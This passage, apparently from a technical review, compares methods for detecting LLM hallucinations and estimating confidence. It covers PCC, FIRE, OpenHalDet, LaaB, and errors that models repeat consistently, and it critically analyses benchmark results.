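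For this test, the researchers applied a logistic function to the difference between the two verdict tokens' log-probabilities. The standard logistic function gives the direct confidence in the chosen verdict, so the second row is in effect direct confidence from token probabilities. It beat stated confidence in only eight of the 15 pairs, so token probabilities were not clearly the better direct score in this test either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro they were worse on all three datasets, perhaps because that model reasons before answering and its verdict is already fixed when it writes the label.

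Almost any lower score would reduce the error of an overconfident model, so the large improvement from consistency is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its certainty is always 0.95, so its error is 0.35. If every claim had a consistency of exactly 0.5, the combined score would always be 0.66 and the error would fall to about 0.06, even though the score would not help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

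AUROC is a better test of that. Here it measures how well confidence ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones, not how well a score ranks false statements above true ones. Wang and colleagues report that PCC had a higher AUROC than stated confidence except with GPT-4o on SciFact, and that the improvement was largest on HoVER. This suggests that the explanations add some information. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain without the certainty signal, since the paper discusses AUROC only for certainty and consistency combined.

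### Deciding when to search

PCC's fact-checker uses the two signals separately, with a threshold for each:

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers without searching |
| High | Low | Shows the model the most contradictory explanations and has it write a search query to settle the disagreement |
| Low | High | Has the model consider what information is missing and write a query for it |
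| Low | Low | Starts a "deep search", in which an AI agent repeatedly searches, reads and revises its queries |

The researchers set the thresholds by looking at the distribution of each score, and they don't mention using separate claims for this. They acknowledge that fixed thresholds may not suit other models or subjects.

The closest earlier system is *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024). At each step, the model gives a final verdict if it considers itself confident, and otherwise writes another search query. The table compares the two systems by F1 score, in percent, with true claims first and false claims second in each cell.

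| Model | SciFact, FIRE | SciFact, PCC | FELM-WK, FIRE | FELM-WK, PCC | HoVER, FIRE | HoVER, PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 / 58 | 72 / 62 | 77 / 63 | 79 / 68 | 39 / 66 | 52 / 76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67 / 57 | 68 / 55 | 71 / 53 | 76 / 60 | 30 / 70 | 45 / 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 / 54 | 79 / 65 | 74 / 71 | 77 / 74 | 50 / 72 | 53 / 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 / 58 | 75 / 60 | 73 / 70 | 76 / 72 | 26 / 73 | 43 / 70 |
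| Mistral-7B | 79 / 57 | 82 / 53 | 56 / 52 | 60 / 55 | 48 / 58 | 52 / 61 |

PCC scored higher in 27 of the 30 comparisons. In the introduction, Wang and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 15.2%" on false claims, which is the rise from 66 to 76 with GPT-4o on HoVER. With GPT-4o, PCC also beat three systems that search for every claim (FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and SAFE), although SAFE scored 68 on the same false HoVER claims. Wang and colleagues say the gains are largest on false claims, but the average gain over FIRE is 3.0 points on false claims and 5.9 on true ones. Many of the individual gaps are small for samples of this size, since an accuracy of 70% on 187 claims has a standard error of more than three points.

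These figures also combine the effects of two changes, because PCC differs from FIRE in both its search methods and its rule for when to search. To separate them, the researchers gave both rules the same search module and changed only the confidence signal. PCC again had a higher average F1 with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on SciFact, FELM-WK and a third dataset, FacTool-QA. The researchers did not run this comparison on HoVER, where the gains for three of the five models were largest, so the deep search agent may account for much of those gains.

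The rule for when to search seems to matter most for weak models. With GPT-3.5-turbo on FELM-WK, the F1 score for false claims was 23 with FIRE and 66 with PCC. With GPT-4.1, the scores were 65 and 68. GPT-3.5-turbo presumably reported high confidence in many false claims, so FIRE never searched for evidence about them.

The results on how to search are harder to interpret. When certainty was high and consistency low, targeted queries based on the contradictory explanations beat deep search on all three datasets, including by 67 to 55 on FELM-WK. For low certainty and high consistency, the paper's table and text disagree. In the table, targeted queries score higher on SciFact and HoVER, but the text reverses both pairs of numbers and concludes that deep search is better. If the text is right, the system uses the wrong kind of search in this case.

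### Does it save money?

Wang and colleagues present efficiency as a main benefit of PCC, but they report neither the number of searches nor the costs. PCC's higher accuracy could therefore come partly from searching more often than FIRE, since low consistency scores would cause more searches.

Xie and colleagues report that FIRE had already cut spending on language models by a factor of 7.6 and on searches by a factor of 16.5, compared with earlier systems. On 631 claims with GPT-4o, the model calls cost $10.45 and the searches $1.47, or about a tenth of a cent per search. PCC adds a certainty check and at least two explanations for every claim, including those that need no search. With an expensive model, the extra explanations might cost more than the searches they prevent, although skipping a search also saves the cost of processing the results with the model.

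### Confident errors and the limits of searching

Skipping a search is safe only if confident verdicts are usually right. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to judge claims from fact-checking collections, ten times per claim and without evidence. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict all ten times on about 96% of the claims, and more than a third of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. About 11% of Qwen3-32B's unanimous verdicts were wrong. A system that searched only when the ten verdicts differed would miss nearly all of GPT-4o mini's errors. PCC's consistency signal would have to catch those errors, but Sun and colleagues did not test that signal.

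Even when the researchers showed the models accurate evidence against a unanimous wrong verdict, the models changed that verdict only 25% to 44% of the time.

Other studies also find that deciding when to search solves only part of the problem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a FIRE-style system that could request a second search. Compared with a single search, this option raised accuracy from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 claims from AVeriTeC but lowered it from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 climate claims. Supplying the correct evidence raised accuracy to 87.3% on the AVeriTeC claims and 70.9% on the climate claims, so the quality of the search mattered more than the decision to repeat it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single search found all the reference evidence for 226 of 228 claims in datasets where evidence was easy to find. The model had all the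 evidence in 56 of the 62 errors on those claims, so no rule for when to search could have prevented those 56.

PCC is also hard to run on many newer commercial models, because the certainty signal needs token probabilities. Hsiao reports that Google stopped providing them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, and OpenAI offered them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. The consistency signal needs only text, and in Wang and colleagues' calibration tests, consistency alone did about as well as the two signals combined. A text-only version could use the model's stated confidence as the second signal, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

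## Direct confidence and consistency compared across detection benchmarks

The researchers who built most of the systems described so far also chose the data, models and rival methods for testing them. Three benchmarks from 2026 test many detectors under the same conditions. Nearly all the consistency methods they include compare repeated answers to one question without checking any premises, so their results against direct confidence don't establish whether premise checks work. The benchmarks do show how well the alternatives to premise checks perform, and one includes an argument tree.

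### Two forms of direct confidence in OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues built the OpenHalDet benchmark from 17 datasets. Four open-weight models responded to all of them, and Llama-3.3-70B responded to seven. Sixteen detectors scored each model's responses. GPT-4o-mini compared every response with reference answers and labelled it correct or hallucinated. The benchmark excludes cases where the model declined to answer. Eight of the datasets test question answering. The others include summarisation, maths, code and tool use, where a "hallucination" is often a wrong calculation or a conflict with a supplied document rather than a false statement about the world.

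The benchmark measures direct confidence in two ways. For stated confidence, the model receives its own answer and returns only a number between 0 and 1. For self-evaluation, the model is prompted to act as a strict teacher and end its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the token probability of "Correct". The table gives average AUROC in percent. The last column shows the best of three checks that compare five sampled texts: two versions of SelfCheckGPT and a simple measure of shared wording.

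| Model | Stated confidence | Self-evaluation | Best check on repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.8 | 70.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, seven datasets | 70.7 | 74.0 | 67.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing sampled answers is generally more informative than a model's stated confidence. This holds on the four smaller models, although the margin on Qwen3-14B is only 0.9 points. But they classify self-evaluation separately because it uses token probabilities, although it is just as much a form of direct confidence. If we count it, direct confidence clearly outperforms sample comparison on both Qwen models and the 70B model, and does about two points worse on the two small Llamas.

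Some of these averages include very small test sets. All the HotpotQA scores for Qwen3-8B are close to multiples of 1/128, as they would be if there were only 64 pairs of one false and one true answer to rank. Self-evaluation scored 96.9 on HotpotQA. Without that dataset, its average for Qwen3-8B falls from 71.8 to 70.2, still almost eight points above the best check on repeated answers.

Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of the original answer were when the model wrote them, so it needs no further call to the model. On Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 73.2, higher than self-evaluation or any check on repeated answers.

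### An argument tree among 24 methods

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that estimate uncertainty using only a model's text. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Each answered 500 questions from each of four datasets and, by default, reasoned before answering. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA required free-form answers (CoQA's questions are part of a conversation about a passage), and TruthfulQA was multiple-choice. All methods that sample repeatedly used five samples.

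Two of the methods, the ArgLLM and T3, generate reasons. The ArgLLM has two levels of arguments and uses the model's confidence in the answer as the starting score. T3, which works only on multiple-choice questions, has the model write an explanation in favour of each option, then read all the explanations and give its confidence in the most likely answers.

The table shows average AUROC in percent. The call counts follow from how the methods work and include the call that produces the answer.

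| Method | Calls to the model | Free answers | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
| Confidence divided among several answers | 1 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 76.1 | 69.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6 | 78.3 | – |
| DiNCo | about 6 | 81.7 | – |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 5 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| Divided confidence, five samples | 5 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| ArgLLM | up to 14 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
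| T3 | one per option, plus one | – | 85.8 |

On free answers, the ArgLLM separated right answers from wrong ones no better than a single stated confidence did, with averages of 72.10 and 72.15 respectively. This agrees with the tests by Freedman and colleagues, where adding arguments to the model's stated confidence changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The ArgLLM's calibration error was lower, at 19.8% against 23.5%, so the arguments did bring down some scores that were too high.

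The average combines gains for some models with losses for others. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the ArgLLM scored 2 to 9 points higher than stated confidence for both Qwen models and 2 to 6 points lower for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Perhaps arguments help when a model's first estimate is poor and hurt when it is better. This pattern doesn't hold on TruthfulQA, where the ArgLLM did better for every model except Qwen3-30B. Some of these differences may also come from wording, because the ArgLLM uses its own prompt to ask for confidence in the answer, and the benchmark has no run of that prompt without arguments.

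Wang and Zhang suggest that the arguments sometimes concern secondary points instead of the evidence that decides whether the answer is right. They also think that overconfidence in scoring individual arguments spreads up the tree.

T3 gives the most favourable result for generated reasons. Its last step asks the model to name its best answers with a confidence for each, a prompt that also exists as a separate method. On TruthfulQA, that prompt alone scored 80.0, and adding the explanations raised the score to 85.8, with a gain for every model. But repeating the prompt five times without explanations scored 84.8, so repetition alone could produce most of the gain. On DeepSeek-V3.2, T3 also picked the right option only 66% of the time, compared with 78% for the model's ordinary answers.

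The benchmark also supplies T3 with the alternatives, and the correct one is always among them. A detector usually lacks this help, because the model would have to generate the alternatives itself for a statement in running text.

### Confidence in competing answers

Two of the better methods in the table use the rule that the probabilities of incompatible answers can't add up to more than 1. They are closer to this report's subject than SelfCheckGPT is, although neither uses premises.

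The simpler method divides confidence among several answers. In a single reply, the model lists candidates, adds "none of the above", and gives each a probability so that they sum to 1. If it gives Sydney 0.9, it has only 0.1 left for Canberra and everything else, so it can't also give a conflicting answer high confidence. This method takes one call, like ordinary stated confidence, and scored five points higher on free-form answers.

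DiNCo lets the conflict arise and then corrects for it. The model gives candidate answers with separate confidence scores, and the method divides the score of the best candidate by the total whenever the total exceeds 1:

normalised confidence = c / max(1, c + sum of the scores of competing answers)

An NLI model reduces the weight of candidates that don't contradict the chosen answer or that repeat one another. If Sydney gets a confidence of 0.9 and Canberra 0.8, and the NLI model rates them as fully contradictory, Sydney's normalised confidence is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53.

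The final DiNCo score is the average of this figure and a measure of sampling consistency. If the model answers "Sydney" all five times, its sampling consistency is 1 and the final score rises to 0.76, which partly undoes the correction. If the model gave a different answer each time, averaging would lower the score.

DiNCo, which combines sampling consistency with confidence in competing answers, scored 81.7 on free answers, 3.4 points more than SelfCheckGPT. Wang and Zhang report only the combined score, so we can't tell how much the competing answers contribute. BSDetector combines sampling consistency with the model's own verdict on the answer ("correct", "incorrect" or "not sure"), and it scored 77.6. The two methods weight their signals differently, but the four-point gap suggests that confidence in competing answers adds information that a plain verdict doesn't.

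### The same number of calls

Researchers usually compare a premise check, which makes many calls to the model, with a direct score that takes one. This favors the premise check, because a direct score also improves with more calls, as the five-sample rows of the table show. Wang and Zhang group five sampled answers by meaning, average the stated confidence within each group, and keep the answer whose group has the highest average. This raised AUROC on free answers from 72.2 to 80.8, 2.5 points above SelfCheckGPT with a similar number of calls.

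Asking for confidence along with each of five answers improved on direct confidence by 8.6 points. Belief Tree Propagation's largest gain over direct confidence was 8.8 points, and the method can take about 40 calls for one sentence. The two gains come from different tasks, and Hou and colleagues took their direct scores from token probabilities, which repetition may improve less. Still, a premise check that performs better than a single direct score may perform worse than five direct scores combined.

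ArgLLM is the only tree-based method that we can compare in this way. With up to 14 calls, it scored lower than stated confidence with five samples, by 8.7 points on free answers and 3.7 points on TruthfulQA.

When Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples on Qwen3-4B, consistency checks on repeated answers generally improved with more samples, but the performance of methods based on stated confidence rose and fell without a steady gain. It is therefore unclear how well direct confidence would perform with the 40 calls that BTProp can use.

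Calls are also a rough measure of cost, because some replies are much longer than others. Li and colleagues timed the detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. The average times per dataset were:

- 11 seconds for stated confidence, with one extra reply of about three tokens per example
- 174 seconds for self-evaluation, with one extra reply of about 68 tokens
- about 440 seconds for either version of SelfCheckGPT, with five extra replies totalling 224 tokens.

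### Model size and family

Whether direct confidence or sampling consistency wins depends heavily on which model is answering. TriviaQA is the clearest place to see this, because its questions ask for short facts. These are the AUROC scores from OpenHalDet:

| TriviaQA | Stated confidence | Self-evaluation | SelfCheckGPT, NLI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.3 | 76.2 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6 | 87.8 | 92.0 |
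| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 85.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.7 | 78.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.7 | 86.1 | 82.6 |

SelfCheckGPT beats self-evaluation on the three smaller models and loses on the two larger ones. The ranking also reverses on the seven datasets where Li and colleagues ran the 70B model. The best check on repeated answers averaged 73.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 67.2 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 72.2 and 74.0 for self-evaluation. One likely reason is that a larger model has learned more answers firmly, including some wrong ones, and repeats them every time. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

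Wang and Zhang's results partly agree. For three of their four models, SelfCheckGPT beat a single stated confidence on free answers by 6 to 12 points. For GPT-5-mini, stated confidence was slightly ahead (76.6 to 75.0), and dividing confidence among several answers scored 81.7. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words its answers more variably, which would make true answers look inconsistent. GPT-5-mini's average is also uncertain, because it got only about 22 of the 500 CoQA questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't fit a simple trend with accuracy, because its TriviaQA answers were almost as accurate as GPT-5-mini's, yet SelfCheckGPT kept a large lead on the other two datasets.

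Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, offer more evidence that direct scores improve with model size. They tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, as well as DeepSeek-V3. Within each family, stated confidence and P(True) worked about 10% better on the larger model. Both measures also worked better on Qwen3 than on Llama 3.2.

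On these small models, direct confidence did poorly overall. When the models answered without reasoning, Deg and EigV did best of 16 methods across seven performance measures. Both use an NLI model to measure how much sampled answers agree. Stated confidence and P(True) ranked in the third tier. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, for example, AUROC was 57.7 for stated confidence, 65.0 for P(True) and 69.9 for both Deg and EigV.

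This ranking may not be fair, because the methods don't seem to have judged the same answers. With Qwen3-1.7B on the maths questions of GSM8K, most methods had an AUC-PR of about 2% for finding correct answers, but stated confidence had 18% and P(True) 14%. None of these methods ranked answers much better than guessing, so each one's AUC-PR should be close to the share of correct answers among those it judged. Stated confidence and P(True) were therefore probably tested with a different prompt that led to more correct answers.

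The newest models in the three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2025. King and colleagues (on agents' work) and Potash (on conflicting probabilities) tested 2026 models, but these narrower studies don't show how direct confidence and repeated answers compare when such a model states an ordinary fact.

### Answer format and reasoning

Even among short answers, the format affects which method does better. For Qwen3-8B in OpenHalDet, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT beat self-evaluation on TriviaQA but did far worse on multiple-choice questions. It scored 59.6 against 76.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 58.1 against 73.2 on CommonsenseQA. A model answering freely can give a different wrong answer each time, but with only four or five options it may pick the same wrong one repeatedly, even if it has learned little about the subject.

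None of the three benchmarks tests long factual texts, such as biographies. The longer texts in OpenHalDet are summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, where a detector has to find conflicts with the source. On the summaries, neither form of direct confidence scored above 64 on the four smaller models, while the best check on repeated answers scored between 59 and 70. The best evidence on long factual texts is therefore still the biography test by Hou and colleagues, where SelfCheckGPT clearly beat direct confidence.

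Reasoning can change the results both when the model answers the question and when it judges its answer. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B got almost every GSM8K question wrong, and all 16 methods that Ou and colleagues tested had an AUROC between 35 and 55. In OpenHalDet, where the models worked through these problems step by step, self-evaluation reached 81.2 with Qwen3-8B, and SelfCheckGPT reached 83.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. The models in OpenHalDet are also much larger, so reasoning explains only some of this difference.

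Self-evaluation may have beaten stated confidence in OpenHalDet partly because its prompt lets the model write an assessment before its verdict, while the stated-confidence prompt allows only a number. On maths problems with Qwen3-8B, self-evaluation scored 77.3 and stated confidence 53.9. But self-evaluation also takes its score from token probabilities, which give a finer scale than round numbers such as 0.9 or 1.0, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects. Reasoning first doesn't always help, since it made GPT-3.5 much worse at judging the science statements in the BTProp tests.

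### LaaB: training on the link between an answer and its judgement

The methods above either choose between direct confidence and another signal or average the two. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced LaaB, which uses a logical rule to train a detector on both. Unlike the other systems covered here, LaaB needs labelled answers and access to the model's internal activations. Detectors of this kind were the most accurate in OpenHalDet, where their best average was between 75 and 79 on each of the four smaller models.

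The language model first answers a question. It then has to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether its answer is factual. This judgement is itself a statement that can be true or false, and its truth depends on the truth of the answer:

| The model's judgement | If the answer is true | If the answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | The judgement is right | The judgement is wrong |
| "No" | The judgement is wrong | The judgement is right |

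LaaB trains two small classifiers. One uses the model's internal signals for the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is false, and the other uses the signals for the judgement to estimate the probability that the judgement is wrong. LaaB uses the table above to convert the second estimate into another estimate of the probability that the answer is false, and training penalises any gap between this and the first classifier's estimate.

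Suppose the model answers "Sydney" and then says "no" when asked whether that is right. If the judgement classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that "no" is correct, the implied probability that "Sydney" is false is also 0.8. If the answer classifier puts that probability at only 0.3, the penalty pushes the two figures towards each other. Both classifiers also learn from the correct labels, so they can't satisfy the rule simply by agreeing on a wrong value.

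After training, LaaB checks new answers with the answer classifier alone and no longer uses the model's judgement or the logical rule.

Mi and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, MMLU, NQ-Open and HaluEval. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and for false answers. The table gives the mean over the four datasets, in percent, for the version of LaaB that reads hidden states (the activations in the model's layers). SelfCheckGPT used 15 samples.

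| Model | Yes-or-no judgement | SelfCheckGPT | Hidden states alone | LaaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2 | 70.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.1 | 66.6 | 72.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.4 | 68.5 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.3 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

LaaB scores 7 to 28 points higher than the model's own judgement, but most of that gain comes from the hidden states. It scores only 0.9 to 1.5 points higher than a classifier that uses the hidden states of the answer alone. Mi and colleagues also applied LaaB to classifiers that use token predictions or attention patterns. Across all three kinds of classifier, the improvement was fairly consistent, with macro-F1 rising in 40 of 48 cases.

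The benefit was larger on unfamiliar data. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B that trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, LaaB raised the average for hidden states from 65.8 to 69.0. The LaaB paper suggests that a pattern peculiar to one dataset is less likely to appear in both the answer and the judgement, so the rule favours signals that also work on other datasets.

The internal signals are also better than the model's stated judgement for detecting false answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the "yes" or "no" alone had a macro-F1 of 61.2. The classifier that reads the hidden states behind that word reached 73.5, almost as high as the one that reads the answer. Using both classifiers at test time gave 75.7, only slightly higher than LaaB's 75.2, and required an extra call to get the judgement.

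Once we know whether the judgement was "yes" or "no", knowing whether the answer is true tells us whether the judgement is true, and vice versa. The rule can therefore pass evidence from one classifier to the other but can't add new evidence. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two signals can't in theory correct an answer when both are wrong. A few such answers did come out right after training, which they attribute to learning from the labels.

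## False statements that a model supports consistently

The main objection to premise checks is that, as with LaaB's two signals, all the scores can be wrong together. A model that believes a falsehood may also believe the claims that fit it, and then there is no conflict to find. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A premise check counts against a statement only if the model gives a low score to a claim that supports it or a high score to a claim that conflicts with it.
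2. The scores, and usually the premises too, come from a single model.
3. Mistaken beliefs spread. A model that takes Sydney for the capital of Australia will probably also accept that the federal parliament meets there.
4. The false statement and its premises then get much the same scores as a true statement and its premises would.
5. The check therefore leaves the false statement's score where it was, or raises it.

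Most of this follows from how the methods work. The strength of the objection depends on how often mistakes spread to related claims, which is an empirical question.

### Counting one mistake several times

Belief Tree Propagation treats premises that come from the same mistake as independent evidence, which is why five paraphrases of one reason could raise the probability at its root from 0.67 to 0.94. The extra premises should add little, as a simple example shows. Suppose we ask a model about premises that are all true if Sydney is the capital of Australia and all false if it isn't. The model accepts 95% of true premises. If Sydney isn't the capital, there is a 30% chance that the model mistakes it for the capital, in which case it also accepts 95% of the premises. Otherwise, it accepts 5% of them.

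One accepted premise is 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 2.97 times as likely if Sydney is the capital as if it isn't. If we started at even odds, the probability for Sydney is now 0.75. For two accepted premises, a method that assumes independence squares this ratio and arrives at 0.90. The correct calculation considers both acceptances together:

0.95² / (0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05²) = 3.31

This gives only 0.77, so the second premise adds two percentage points instead of 15.

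| Accepted premises | Probability if counted as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.77 |

More premises can't raise the correct figure above 0.77. They show that the model did not accept them by chance, but a model that is right about Sydney and a model that is confused about it accept the same premises. Counting the premises as independent can also rank a false statement with five premises from one misconception above a true statement with two separate reasons.

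Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for how many independent sources *k* dependent ones are worth, which holds when the errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Two sources with a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.05 independent sources. The values differ slightly for true-or-false reports. Shao and colleagues calculate that three agreeing reports, each right 65% of the time, are worth 3.0 independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1.0 if they are copies. Starting from even odds, three uncorrelated reports raise the probability that the statement is true to 0.86, compared with 0.65 for three copies.

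Counting all premises with a common origin as one avoids double-counting, but it discards evidence when the premises are partly independent. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them to count each source once. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The prompts stated how dependent the reports were, which a premise checker would have to estimate.

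When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its errors can be very highly correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open-weight models estimate 529 quantities, collecting about 350 answers from each model to each question. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a median correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The correlation between errors from two different models was 0.59. At that correlation, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

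Answers to the same question varied independently, but around a wrong typical answer, and averaging can't remove that error. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that samples lose even this independence when they continue from the same piece of reasoning, so scoring each premise in a separate call is safer. However, the answers were repeated numerical estimates, and two premises about different facts may share much less of their error.

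### Errors that are both stable and confident

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts hallucinations into four types by whether the model repeats the answer when sampled again and whether it is confident in that answer. The types are drift, entrenched, confabulation and knotted. Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four datasets.

One worked example, Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, has enough detail to count each type among the model's 205 false answers. An NLI model measured consistency across five samples, and P(True) measured confidence.

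| Type | Same answer each time | Confident | What can detect it, according to Chauhan | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No | No | Sampling consistency, confidence or another model | 119 (58%) |
| Knotted | Yes | No | Confidence or another model | 28 (14%) |
| Drift | No | Yes | Sampling consistency or another model | 23 (11%) |
| Entrenched | Yes | Yes | Only an independently trained model | 35 (17%) |

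Both detectors missed the same 17% of the false answers. Flagging every answer that either one flagged would catch the other 83%, but would also flag 93 of the 295 correct answers. The 17% depends heavily on the thresholds, which Chauhan chose to separate right from wrong answers as well as possible. The threshold for P(True) was 0.996, so a false answer that scored 0.99 counted as unconfident. With a more ordinary threshold, such as 0.9, the share that both detectors miss would be the same or larger.

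Entrenched errors may make up a larger share of stronger models' mistakes. On TriviaQA, the best detector of each kind had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini. These results are consistent with a shift towards stable, confident errors but don't prove one, because the published shares for the larger models count correct answers as well as errors.

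*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on model size. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

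Tan and colleagues also tested how well detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 88 | 46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 75 | 56 |
| P(True) | 79 | 66 |

Semantic entropy falls below 50 because these errors are by definition the same in every sample, while some correct answers vary. P(True) also gets worse but remains the best of the three. A model can repeat a wrong answer every time and still give it a lower score than its correct answers, so direct confidence detects some errors that repeated sampling can't.

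In Chauhan's study, all detectors did badly on a harder set of 500 questions with no known answer. The models answered about 90% of them. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331, so P(True) tended to be higher for invented answers than for appropriate refusals. The labels are rough, because the grader looked for set phrases such as "I don't know" and would count a sensible refusal worded differently as a hallucination. Chauhan classifies 62% to 72% of the responses as entrenched. But the consistency measure gave every response from GPT-4o and Gemini the same score, so the figures for those two models reflect only confidence.

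A different model can help detect a false statement if it doesn't share the mistake. On Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers, AUROC was 0.844 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.667 with Llama as its own judge, and 0.791 with Llama's P(True). But on GPT-4o's own answers, AUROC was 0.651 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, slightly below GPT-4o's P(True).

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is probably a favourable case because the two models come from different developers, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A shared error is also hard to correct, because models adopt a wrong answer from an outside source more often when they already find it plausible (*Evidence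 Integration in Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Coherent explanations of false claims

If a model's explanations of a false claim were incoherent, the incoherence would reveal the error. Bhatt (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The model writes several explanations of why a claim is true. For each pair, the method divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, then averages the results.

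Bhatt reports that this signal failed to distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. The proposed explanation is that a model asked why a false claim is true assumes that it is and gives the same wrong reasons each time. If so, agreement among one-sided explanations indicates only that the model can defend the claim.

This is weak evidence for the objection. The test used 200 items with a supplied document, so the errors were conflicts with that document rather than false statements about the world. Bhatt reports results only for detectors that combined the signal with other signals. Word overlap is also a poor measure of coherence. "The shell surrounds the yolk" and "the yolk surrounds the shell" contain the same words but contradict each other.

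### Related facts and weakly held answers

The objection is strongest for misconceptions, because they come with other beliefs that fit them. Many hallucinations are more like guesses. A model that invents a person's year of birth may have no beliefs about their schooling or first job that fit that year, so asking about those could reveal that the year was a guess.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with at least one false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. This is some evidence for scoring each premise in a separate call, although a low score for a supporting premise often has little effect on the root statement. The models are also old, and the questions tended to produce this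 behaviour.

*Illusions of Confidence* measures how well a model knows the facts around an answer. Its score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), combines the target question with *m* related questions:

NCB = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Each *p* is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The second factor is a geometric mean, so adding more related questions does not by itself lower the score, but one badly answered question lowers it sharply. If a model always answers the target correctly and gets its four related questions right 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, NCB is 0.62, whereas an ordinary average of the four would give 0.73. If the model never gets one of the related questions right, NCB is zero.

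The dataset has 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions. Some ask about attributes of the correct answer, some ask about things that must be true if that answer is correct, and some ask the model to pick the answer out from similar names.

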